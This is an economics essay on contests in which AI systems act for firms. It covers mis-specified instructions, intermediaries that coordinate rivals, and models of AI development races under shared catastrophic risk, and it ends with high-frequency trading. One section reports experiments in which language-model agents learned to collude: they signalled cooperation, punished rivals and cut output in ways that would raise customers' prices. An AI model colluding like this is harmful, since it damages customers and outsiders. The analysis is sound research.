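None of these models includes an AI system, so applying them to one requires inference. Baik uses Fershtman and Kalai's (1997) distinction between incentive and instructive delegation. In incentive delegation, the principal sets the agent's pay and the agent then does what pays best, as when a lawyer works for a share of an estate. In instructive delegation, the principal gives the agent instructions to follow. Telling an AI system to maximise the firm's expected profit is much closer to instructive delegation.

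The firm pays for the computing power and keeps the whole prize. If the system follows the instruction correctly, it competes for a stake of 100 and spends 25, as the firm itself would. Two such firms spend 50 in total, three times as much as the heirs with lawyers, because their agents don't have the smaller stake that restrained the lawyers' spending.

The firms could try to restore it by telling their systems to spend only 8.3 each. Each firm would then expect a profit of 41.7, which is more than the heirs get, because no lawyer takes a share. But either firm could quietly change the figure to 20.5 and expect 50.6. An heir cannot do this, because getting more work out of the lawyer requires giving up more of the estate.

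How the AI system's supplier charges could also matter. A supplier that pays for the computing power, decides how much to use and collects a fee only after a win would hold back for the same reason as the lawyer. A supplier that charges for usage and controls the amount would earn more by using more.

#### When the system gets the instruction wrong

Suppose one firm's system treats a contract worth 100 as worth 150, perhaps because it counts follow-up work the firm does not expect to get. In equilibrium, that firm spends 36 and its rival spends 24. The firm's expected profit falls only from 25 to 24, so it might never notice the mistake, especially if nobody reviews the system's bids. The rival's expected profit falls from 25 to 16. If both systems make the same mistake, the firms together spend 75 and each has an expected profit of 12.5.

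Errors can also reduce spending. If both systems treated the contract as worth 50, each firm would spend 12.5 and keep 37.5. An instruction to win that doesn't mention cost is riskier because only the budget limits spending. Replacing a lawyer with an AI system therefore does not remove the gap between what the firm wants and what its agent does. The gap now depends on how well the instruction captures the firm's aims and how accurately the system follows it, and the gap no longer reliably lowers spending.

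### Handing both sides to one intermediary

Two firms might instead let the same platform, or a group of coordinated AI agents, compete for both. The platform or agents could then have both firms spend very little and split the prize. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) studied when such an arrangement could last, partly because AI agents make it easier to set up.

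They use an idea called coarse correlated equilibrium. An intermediary draws up a plan for both firms' efforts, which may be random and may link one firm's effort to the other's. Each firm decides whether to join before it learns which efforts the plan will select. If a firm opts out, it chooses a fixed effort, and the intermediary goes on playing the other firm's part as planned. The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither firm gains on average by opting out. In symbols, where E is the average over the plan and uᵢ is firm *i*'s payoff, the condition is

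E[uᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(y, xⱼ)]

for both firms and for every fixed effort y.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg proved that some two-player contests have only one such plan, the ordinary equilibrium. The result holds when the contest always awards the whole prize and has a strict pure equilibrium, meaning that neither firm randomises and either would be worse off if it alone changed its effort. The firms may have different costs and value the prize differently. The result covers Tullock's rule for two equal rivals at every r up to 2.

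With a prize of 100 and r equal to 1, it is easy to check. Take any planned efforts x₁ and x₂, and work out how much each firm would gain by opting out and spending 25 instead. Because the firms' chances always add up to one, the two gains sum to

(x₁ − 25)² / (x₁ + 25) + (x₂ − 25)² / (x₂ + 25)

This is positive unless both efforts are 25, so under any other plan at least one firm expects to gain by leaving. For example, if the intermediary has both firms spend 10, each expects 40 by staying and 46.4 by leaving and spending 25.

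The same result applies to some learning programs. If a program adjusts its choices until no fixed choice would have done better on average, its play ends up among the coarse correlated equilibria. Two such programs in this contest would therefore settle at 25 each, even if neither had computed the equilibrium in advance.

This is consistent with Wärneryd, where a lawyer's contract changes the stake of whoever chooses the effort. The intermediary does not change any firm's stake, so each firm still wants to outspend a restrained rival.

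#### Contests that escape the result

When r is above 2, two equal rivals have no pure equilibrium, so the proof does not apply. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also show that a symmetric game with a finite number of choices and no pure equilibrium has several coarse correlated equilibria. An intermediary then has some room to coordinate the rivals, but this result alone does not show that the intermediary could reduce their spending.

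With three or more rivals, the existence of a pure equilibrium no longer guarantees a single outcome. Tullock's rule with r equal to 1 and a constant unit cost still has only one outcome with any number of rivals.

The most important exception is an intermediary that can punish a firm for leaving. It could threaten to spend 100 on behalf of the firm that stays. The firm that left could then do no better than spend nothing and earn nothing, so each firm would accept any plan that gave it a profit, including one in which both spend almost nothing. Rivals who meet repeatedly may be able to punish each other without an intermediary. The same rivals meet repeatedly in many commercial contests and in the recent experiments with language models.

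### Experiments with language-model agents

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play two games. In one, the agents bid for shares of a resource. In the two-agent version with equal agents, an agent that bid x against a rival's bid of z received

2x / (x + z) − x

Yao and colleagues call this a resource allocation game, but its payoff formula is that of a Tullock contest with a prize of 2, r = 1 and a unit cost of 1. In equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5.

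The results depended heavily on the prompt. The agents' bids converged to the equilibrium when the prompt told each agent to maximise its payoff in the current round and ignore later rounds. When it asked for the highest total payoff over several rounds, the agents changed their choices slowly, and the results depended on where they started. Their behaviour was unstable when the prompt didn't state the number of rounds.

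In a third version, for a game of ten rounds, the agents were told that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and their costs would fall. They were also told to signal cooperation by bidding well below the equilibrium, to match low bids and to punish high ones. The agents lowered their bids in stages and, in the three runs that Yao and colleagues plot, approached the highest joint payoff.

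In one round, an agent bid 0.1 against a rival's 0.2 and earned about 0.57. Its most profitable reply would have been about 0.43, which would have earned it 0.94. The agent kept its bid at 0.1 for the next round, writing that both would earn 0.9 if the rival matched it. If both agents bid 0.1, together they spend 10 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium.

The other game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. Two equal agents started at the equilibrium of 5 units each. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth both were producing 3.75, the amount that maximises their joint profit. When the experimenters made the rival produce 5.625, the agent raised its output to 5. The agent returned to 3.75 after the rival cut output to 2.5. It also raised its output in the last two rounds, when there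 was little or no future cooperation left to protect.

Cooperation affects outsiders differently in the two games. The Cournot agents cut total output from 10 to 7.5, so their customers would get less and pay more. Rivals who bid less for a fixed prize save resources and harm only the people who benefited from the bidding, if there are any.

#### What the experiments say about the theory

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's result assumes that nobody can punish a firm for opting out, so cooperation in repeated games does not refute it. Yao and colleagues' agents could punish each other, and the cooperative prompt included an instruction to do so. When the agents played single-round games, they reached the outcome that the theory predicts.

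Conditions in real markets may also be less favourable to cooperation. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down when each could see only the total of the others' actions, even though that total was enough to calculate its own payoff. It also broke down when some agents stood to gain much more than others, in which case the agents mostly played their best responses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the prompt, the context and the model.

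A larger difficulty is that the researchers wrote the prompts for both sides, whereas competing firms would each write their own. If one firm's agent bids 0.1 to signal cooperation, a rival whose agent considers only the current round can bid about 0.35 and earn 1.21, compared with 0.9 for matching the low bid. The cooperative agent would earn 0.35 in that round and then retaliate. Whether a firm would still choose the cooperative prompt depends on how often it expects to meet the same rival. No one in the experiment could choose a prompt.

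The resource game is a Tullock contest only in the version where rivals divide the prize in proportion to effort. No published experiment appears to have tested language models in a Tullock contest where one winner, drawn by chance, takes the whole prize. The difference could matter because people play closer to the equilibrium when they share the prize than when one winner takes it all.

*Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto. In this game, each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields, and the larger force at each battlefield wins it. Because each player's total force is fixed, the tournament cannot show whether the models would overspend.

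## Shared catastrophic risk and losses larger than the prize

Rivals in an ordinary contest can't lose more than the prize on average, because any of them could spend nothing and lose nothing. A catastrophe that also harms those who stay out removes this protection. Rivals may then expect to lose more than they could win, even when they all judge their chances correctly.

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, and their efforts to win it create a risk of a disaster that would cost each of them 1,000. If one firm withdraws and the other continues, with a 10 percent risk of disaster, the firm that withdrew still expects to lose 100. It would rather compete if it expects to lose less than 100 by doing so.

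Suppose each rival expects to lose d by staying out. In equilibrium, no rival accepts an expected payoff below −d, so the combined expected losses of n rivals, from both spending and the catastrophe, are at most V + nd. When d is zero, this limit is V, the same as the earlier limit on total spending.

### When the boldest rival sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds this danger to a contest. Each rival develops its own version of a technology and chooses a level, x, for how freely it may operate. For AI, x measures what a system may do on its own. If any rival's x exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the highest x. If there is no catastrophe, the prize is awarded under Tullock's rule, with x as effort. Raising x has no direct cost.

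The model scales payoffs so that each rival loses 1 in a catastrophe and the prize is worth π. In the example above, π is 0.1. A rival that would accept no risk of catastrophe to win has a π of zero. Polborn's historical case is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. He later decided he could accept odds of about three in a million.

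When all rivals choose the same x, none of them gains from going slightly higher if

(n − 1)/n² · πr / (1 + π/n) ≤ ε(x)

If one rival gives its system 1 percent more freedom, its chance of winning rises by r(n − 1)/n² percentage points, and multiplying by π gives the value of that gain. On the right, ε(x) is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1 percent. For example, if that chance falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, the elasticity is 2. A rival would lose 1 + π/n in a catastrophe, where 1 is the damage and π/n is its expected winnings.

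Suppose the danger threshold is exponentially distributed, so that the chance of survival is e^(−λx) for some constant λ. The survival elasticity is then λx. With two rivals and a π of 0.1, the lowest x that meets the condition satisfies λx = 0.0238r. The table gives the results for a prize of 100 and a catastrophe that costs each firm 1,000.

| r | Risk of catastrophe | Expected winnings per firm | Expected catastrophe loss per firm | Expected payoff per firm |
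|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 48.8 | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 47.7 | 46.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 11.2% | 44.4 | 112.2 | −67.8 |

The expected catastrophe losses are close to what Tullock's formula gives for spending in an ordinary contest, which is 25, 50 and 125 per firm. In an ordinary contest, a firm would drop out rather than lose money on average. Here, a firm at r = 5 expects to lose 67.8 if it stays in, but dropping out would forfeit its expected winnings and still leave it with an expected loss of 112.2, so it stays. The two firms' expected catastrophe losses total 224 for a prize of 100, so something very like Tullock's over-dissipation returns.

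A worse catastrophe makes the firms more careful but hardly changes their expected loss. If a catastrophe costs each firm 2,000 instead of 1,000, the risk at r = 1 falls from 2.4 to 1.2 percent, and each firm's expected loss rises only from 23.5 to 24.2. The review model gave a similar result when errors were more harmful.

#### Why everyone matches the most reckless

In any equilibrium without randomising, all rivals choose the same x. The risk depends only on the highest x, so a rival below that level can raise its own x to match it, improving its chance of winning without adding to the risk.

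The rival with the most to gain from winning sets that common level. Suppose one firm values the prize at 100 and the other at 20, with r equal to 1. The risk is still 2.4 percent. The second firm now expects to win 9.8 and lose 23.5, so it would much prefer that both hold back. But if it holds back alone, the risk stays the same and its chance of winning falls.

This result depends on assuming a single threshold, which would fit a flaw that all the rivals' systems share. If each system could instead fail in its own way, a firm would have some reason to be cautious, because it would remove at least the risk from its own system. Direct costs also weaken the result. Polborn notes that if raising x requires investment, rivals who value the prize much less may stop at a lower level.

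The table shows only the safest equilibrium. If one firm gives its AI complete freedom, the other loses nothing more by doing the same, so complete freedom for both AIs is always an equilibrium too. Polborn follows Hirshleifer's argument that rivals would naturally settle on the best available equilibrium. But when r is high enough, complete freedom is the only equilibrium. If complete freedom carried a 30 percent risk, for example, this would happen once r exceeded about 15.

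#### Two rivals can be the worst number

A single developer would choose a completely safe level because it has nobody to beat. Competition between two developers creates danger, but adding more developers reduces it as long as π is at most 1. With more rivals, a small increase in x is less likely to decide who wins. The damage a developer would suffer from its own recklessness does not shrink, because a catastrophe is just as bad for each victim however many there are. In ordinary pollution problems, by contrast, each polluter bears a smaller share of the harm as the number of polluters grows.

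The condition above, which Polborn's proof about the number of rivals relies on, compares only small changes in x, so a rival might still gain from a large one. Suppose ten rivals compete with an r of 5 and a π of 0.1. The condition gives a risk of 4.4 percent, at which each rival expects to lose 34 on our scale. A rival that doubles its x raises its chance of winning from 10 to 78 percent and expects to lose only 14, so the original level of x is not an equilibrium. The table shows the risk in the safest equilibrium, with and without a check for such large changes.

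| Rivals | r = 1 | r = 5, small changes only | r = 5, all changes checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Two rivals are still the worst case here, but adding rivals reduces the risk less than the condition suggests and can even increase it. With π = 1 and r = 30, three rivals are very slightly riskier than two, although catastrophe is almost certain either way.

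### When more rivals raise the risk

Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It is about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

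The two papers differ in what a cautious firm gives up and what it protects. In Polborn's contest, every firm ends up with a usable system, and holding back only slightly reduces a firm's chance of winning the prize. The boldness of the firm at the top also sets the risk for everyone, including itself. In a race to be first, more rivals make it more likely that another firm will finish before a careful one. The careful firm then loses the prize because of its safety work, and may not prevent the catastrophe, since the winner may have been less careful. Armstrong and colleagues' race has the same feature.

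Each firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive when there are few firms, but becomes negative once the number of firms passes a critical number. Firms race even then. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because a firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

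The effect of adding laboratories also depends on how their dangers combine. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, more laboratories make each one race harder if the industry's total danger, at a given pace of research, does not depend on how many there are. If every additional laboratory brings its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. There is therefore no general rule for shared risks about whether more or fewer rivals are safer. For AI companies that each build their own systems and hope to be first, the models in which more rivals raise the risk seem more realistic.

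The same paper tries to separate the contest from another cause of haste: each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In its main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At a common pace chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of this gap. Averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed reduces the contest's share to 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75.

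These shares are only partly informative because the 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's scenario, and the strength of the contest was chosen so that laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever haste the other forces could not explain.

### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

The rivals in Polborn's model choose once and cannot react to each other. Real firms can watch each other and respond, which might let them stop together. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did.

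In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these remarks and analyse two firms in this position. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that stops alone remains exposed.

In their contest example, each firm's share of the prize depends on the difference between the two technology levels, x₁ and x₂:

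share of firm 1 = e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂))

Here γ measures how strongly a lead raises a firm's share, much as r does under Tullock's rule. A firm's technology also raises the value of what it wins, at a rate assumed here to be 0.3. When the firms are level, a small advance by one of them raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 + γ/2, where 0.3 is new value and γ/2 comes from its rival. A firm that expects its rival not to advance will stop advancing once the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time, reaches 0.3 + γ/2.

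Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The table gives the latest point at which the firms can stop in equilibrium, if each sees immediately when the other stops, and the chance of disaster before then.

| Sensitivity to a lead (γ) | Latest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 94% |

If the two firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0 in every row, because advancing further together would still leave each with half the prize. When γ is 1, there is an equilibrium in which both go all the way to 3.5. The contest then raises the chance of disaster from 22 to 78 percent, even though both firms know the risk exactly and can see everything the other does.

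Letting firms see each other still helps, because it limits the race. Past the latest stopping point, a firm has no reason to continue once its rival has stopped. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too.

#### Late news

The limit can fail if a firm learns late that its rival has stopped. The firm that stopped falls behind while its rival continues unaware, and the danger persists until the news arrives. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

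In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a race that continues would end in disaster after one period on average. Each firm would do best to stop immediately, provided the other does too. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, so delay alone is unlikely to keep the firms racing forever. With faster news, each firm still prefers to stop second, but the extra profit from doing so is small and the firms do not hold out for long.

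#### Doubts about the rival

Doubts about the rival's intentions do more harm. Suppose, in the same example, that news takes two periods to arrive on average and each firm thinks the other might never stop, whatever happens. If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50 percent, the chance that two firms that are willing to stop will race forever is at most about 4 percent.

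Such low levels of trust are enough because racing is so dangerous in this example that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as racing forever. If the hazard is 0.6 per period instead of 1, the same formulas require a chance of about 38 percent before the firms can stop. Rivals may therefore need more trust in each other when a technology's risk is more moderate.

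Faster news can also make cooperation harder. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 percent. Willing firms can agree to stop at the same moment if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If news arrives sooner, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so they can't agree to stop together. Once the delay falls below about 0.6 periods, a willing firm can accept the risk of stopping first and waiting for its rival to follow.

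### The "suicide region"

A firm cannot respond to its rival's restraint if the first deployment settles the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, models two states that compete to deploy AGI first. Let q be the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side and I the leader's cost of deploying. If the leader takes the whole prize, the two sides' expected payoffs are

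leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/q, however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because a state in it will deploy first even though its expected payoff is negative.

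If q is 0.9, D is 1,000 and I is 9, states race at a loss when the prize is between 10 and 121. At a prize of 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 19 and the follower 100. Increasing D to 10,000 raises the upper limit to 1,121 and leaves the lower limit at 10. Tan concludes that a greater danger widens the range in which states race at a loss. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back expects to survive, so the damage from war counts only against striking first, and greater damage deters it more.

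The race can get worse when each state thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose each puts its own chance of safe deployment at 90 percent and its rival's at 85 percent. Deploying first then seems to cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50. Each state would want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and the more it feared a catastrophe, the more eager it would be. Both can believe they are the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong.

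#### If neither side deploys

Tan's comparison leaves out the case where both states wait. The table adds that case and shows one state's expected payoff, assuming the prize is worth 100 and each state is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy.

| This state | Its rival waits | Its rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | −100 |
| Deploys | −19 | −59.5 |

Each side does better to deploy if its rival will deploy, and to wait if its rival will wait. This is a coordination game. It is an equilibrium for both to deploy, and also for both to wait. The loss from a catastrophe, D, no longer cancels out. A higher D makes mutual restraint more valuable and increases the loss from breaking it.

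Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race has already begun. Tan contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can last if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. If so, a state that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed may help cause the race it fears.

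Mutual waiting could still break down if the prize is growing. Once it passes 121, a state gains by deploying even if its rival would have waited. Just before that point, a state loses almost nothing by deploying but loses 100 if it is left behind. Each state would therefore want to deploy slightly before the other, and the same reasoning repeats at each earlier point, moving deployment towards a prize of 10. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting for later work, so the paper doesn't establish how much earlier the states would deploy.

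The same gap affects Tan's prediction that limited disasters, sometimes called warning shots, will have little effect because they only raise estimates of D. But a disaster could also convince each state that the other is now willing to wait, which would change the choice in the table.

### Slowing down without stopping for good

Firms that can speed up again can also restrain each other by threatening to resume the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a speed between zero and one and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of the safe level. The firms can therefore race, or keep pace with safety and avoid the risk entirely.

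A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Two cutoffs then determine what can happen:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), both firms would rather race than keep to the safe pace, even together.
- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
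- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium, and a firm facing a rival that always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

The middle range exists because of rivalry. Its width is (1 − g)b, so it would disappear if a rival's progress did a firm no harm. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms each value pacing at 0.40 and racing at about 0.34, in units of current profit, so both prefer to pace. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses ground without gaining lasting safety.

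Here, unlike in Tan's model, a more dangerous technology makes restraint easier. Faster progress on safety also makes it easier. When the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs. If the hazard rises as technology gets further ahead of safety, greater patience favours pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards they would face later in a race. Firms in the middle range may still not choose to pace.

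#### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. In an extension of the model, rivals see each other's progress only after a fixed delay, when a system goes into use. A firm can race during the delay and build a lead before anyone responds, so pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 0.6 periods. At a hazard of 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.2 periods because cheating is less dangerous. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any delay, because each would keep to the safe pace even if its rival never responded. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is serious but not extreme.

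### Unknown risks and unequal firms

In all of these models, the firms know the formula for the danger. In Polborn's contest, nobody knows where the threshold lies, but everyone agrees on the odds. Real developers disagree widely about the odds. Suppose one of the two firms at r = 1 believes the hazard is half what it really is. It would choose an x twice as high, and its rival would match it, since matching adds no further risk. The true chance of catastrophe would rise from 2.4 to 4.7 percent. With a shared threshold, the most optimistic firm can therefore set the risk for everyone, just as the firm that most wants to win does.

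Another common assumption is that the firms are equal, which probably overstates the risk in Polborn's model. If one firm's AI were four times as strong as the other's at the same level of freedom, it would win 80 percent of the time at r = 1. A little more freedom would then be less likely to change the winner, and the risk would fall to 1.6 percent. Unequal rivals likewise spend less in the ordinary contest. This may not carry over to races between bitter enemies, where a state that is falling behind may take larger risks.

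### Danger that continues after a race stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, developing the technology creates a danger that ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains afterwards. Stopping then only keeps the danger from growing, so a firm weighs its gain from another advance against the growth of the danger instead of its level. A higher level of danger can prolong the race, because firms that already expect a catastrophe have less to lose.

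The change is large in their contest example. When γ is 1, two firms at the same level each raise their profits at a rate of 0.8 by advancing. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a lasting hazard that grows at 0.4, the added danger offsets at most 0.4 of this. The stopping point at 3.5 therefore disappears, and each firm always gains by going a little further than a rival at the same level.

AI delegation falls between these cases. A system that acts without human review can cause harm for as long as a firm uses it, even if the firm has stopped making it more capable. The firm can end that risk by restoring review, but only if it still has people who can do it.

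## Whether the prize is fixed, and what has been measured

Most of the models so far keep the prize the same size however hard the rivals compete, but real markets can grow or shrink. If AI lets firms answer customers within minutes, people may place orders they would otherwise have skipped. If every firm's automated replies are unreliable, some customers may stop buying from any of them.

### When effort changes the prize

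Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, extended Tullock's contest by letting the prize grow with the rivals' total effort. In the simplest version, the prize is V + bX, where X is total effort and b is the value that each unit of effort adds. Let r be 1 and let a unit of effort cost 1. Keep b below 1, so that a unit adds less to the prize than it costs. Rival *i*'s expected payoff is then

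(xᵢ/X)(V + bX) − xᵢ = V · xᵢ/X − (1 − b)xᵢ

The right side is the payoff in an ordinary contest for V in which a unit of effort costs 1 − b. Productive effort therefore has the same effect on the rivals as cheaper effort, and their total effort in equilibrium is

X = (n − 1)V / (n(1 − b))

Their joint surplus is the prize minus what they spend, or V − (1 − b)X. Substituting for X leaves V/n, which doesn't depend on b. The table shows the results for two rivals and a V of 100.

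| Value added per unit (b) | Total effort | Final prize | Rivals' joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| −1 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

When b is 0.5, the rivals create 50 of new value but spend an extra 50 competing. When b is −1, they destroy 25 of the prize but spend 25 less, because effort is less attractive. Each rival earns 25 in every row, so flat profits among firms that adopt AI are poor evidence that AI has not enlarged their market.

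With b below 1, the rivals would together do best with almost no effort, so it is unsurprising that they make too much. A fairer test uses a prize that the first units of effort raise by more than they cost, such as 100 + 20√X. If two rivals acted together, they would stop at a total effort of 100, where another unit adds exactly what it costs, and keep 200 after costs. When they compete, their total effort rises to about 317 and they keep 139. Competition still creates value here, since they would share only 100 without any effort, but they make more effort than is best for them jointly because a rival that adds a unit also takes a larger share of the value that the others created. Chung likewise found that total effort is excessive when the prize grows with it.

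#### When outsiders receive the added value

Customers may get the benefit instead, for example through clearer quotations at the same price. Outsiders then gain or lose b for each unit of effort, while the rivals compete for a fixed prize of 100. The rivals' total effort is 50 whatever b is, so they still keep 50 between them.

| Value added per unit (b) | Everyone's surplus if rivals receive it | Outsiders' gain if they receive it | Everyone's surplus if outsiders receive it |
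|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| −1 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

A benefit is worth more to society when the rivals cannot capture it, because they spend nothing to win it. A harm does less damage to society when the rivals bear it, because they then spend less on competing.

The contest can even leave society better off. If each unit of effort is worth 1.5 to outsiders, they gain 75 and everyone together has 125, compared with 100 if nobody had competed. The rivals still use up half of their prize, but more effort from them would raise the total further.

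### High-frequency trading

Financial markets have the best-measured contest of this kind. High-frequency trading firms use computers that respond to prices within millionths of a second, so nobody can review a trade before it happens.

Much of the controversy concerns latency arbitrage, profiting from a price that is briefly out of date. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago. For a moment, a fund that tracks the same index is still on sale elsewhere at the old price. Whoever buys it first makes an almost certain profit. Many firms see the rise at the same time and know to buy the fund, so the fastest usually wins.

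Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured these gaps between the futures contract and the fund with exchange data recorded to the millisecond. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each opportunity stayed constant, according to the Richmond Fed's summary of the research. This is close to the case where b is zero, because firms spent money on speed and the prize stayed the same size.

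#### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year. Estimating the total for a whole market requires data on failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the usual records of share trading leave out the failures. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem by using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include the exchange's replies to traders whose attempts came too late.

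Their data cover 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies, over 43 trading days from August to October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Some were trying to trade at the old price, and others to withdraw their own offers before anyone could take them. To value a race, they compared its price with the market price a short time later.

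Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for about 22 percent of the trading volume in these shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races when measured one second later.

These small amounts add up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The range depends mostly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It doesn't account for differences between countries' markets, and the total leaves out currencies, bonds and futures.

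Other investors pay for the races. A firm that offers to buy or sell at a stated price sometimes loses money to a faster trader, so it sets less generous prices to cover the risk. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent. The amount is tiny for an ordinary saver, since race profits come to about £42 for every £1 million of shares traded.

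#### How much of this prize the firms spend

The $5 billion, like Krueger's figures for import licences, is the value of the prize. Aquilina and colleagues did not add up what firms spend on microwave links, undersea cables and engineers.

In theory, equal rivals in an all-pay auction together spend the whole prize on average. These races are close to that, but the fastest message does not always win. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, because the time the exchange's computers take to process each message varies slightly at random. The firms may also be unequal. Six of them won 82 percent of the races and accounted for 87 percent of the losses. If some of the six are reliably faster than the others, they may keep a good part of the prize.

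The London data aren't enough to determine whether the prize depends on speed. Trading volume alone explained 81 percent of the daily variation in race profits, which suggests that the amount of trading largely determines the prize. But the firms' equipment probably changed little in nine weeks, so comparing 2005 with 2011 gives better evidence.

#### The case for fast traders

High-frequency trading also has benefits. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reviews research in which fast traders help buyers and sellers who want to trade at different times, by buying from the sellers and later selling to the buyers. It also cites Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, who found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. This makes prices more accurate for everyone. According to the paper, a full accounting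 of the costs and benefits to society is impossible.

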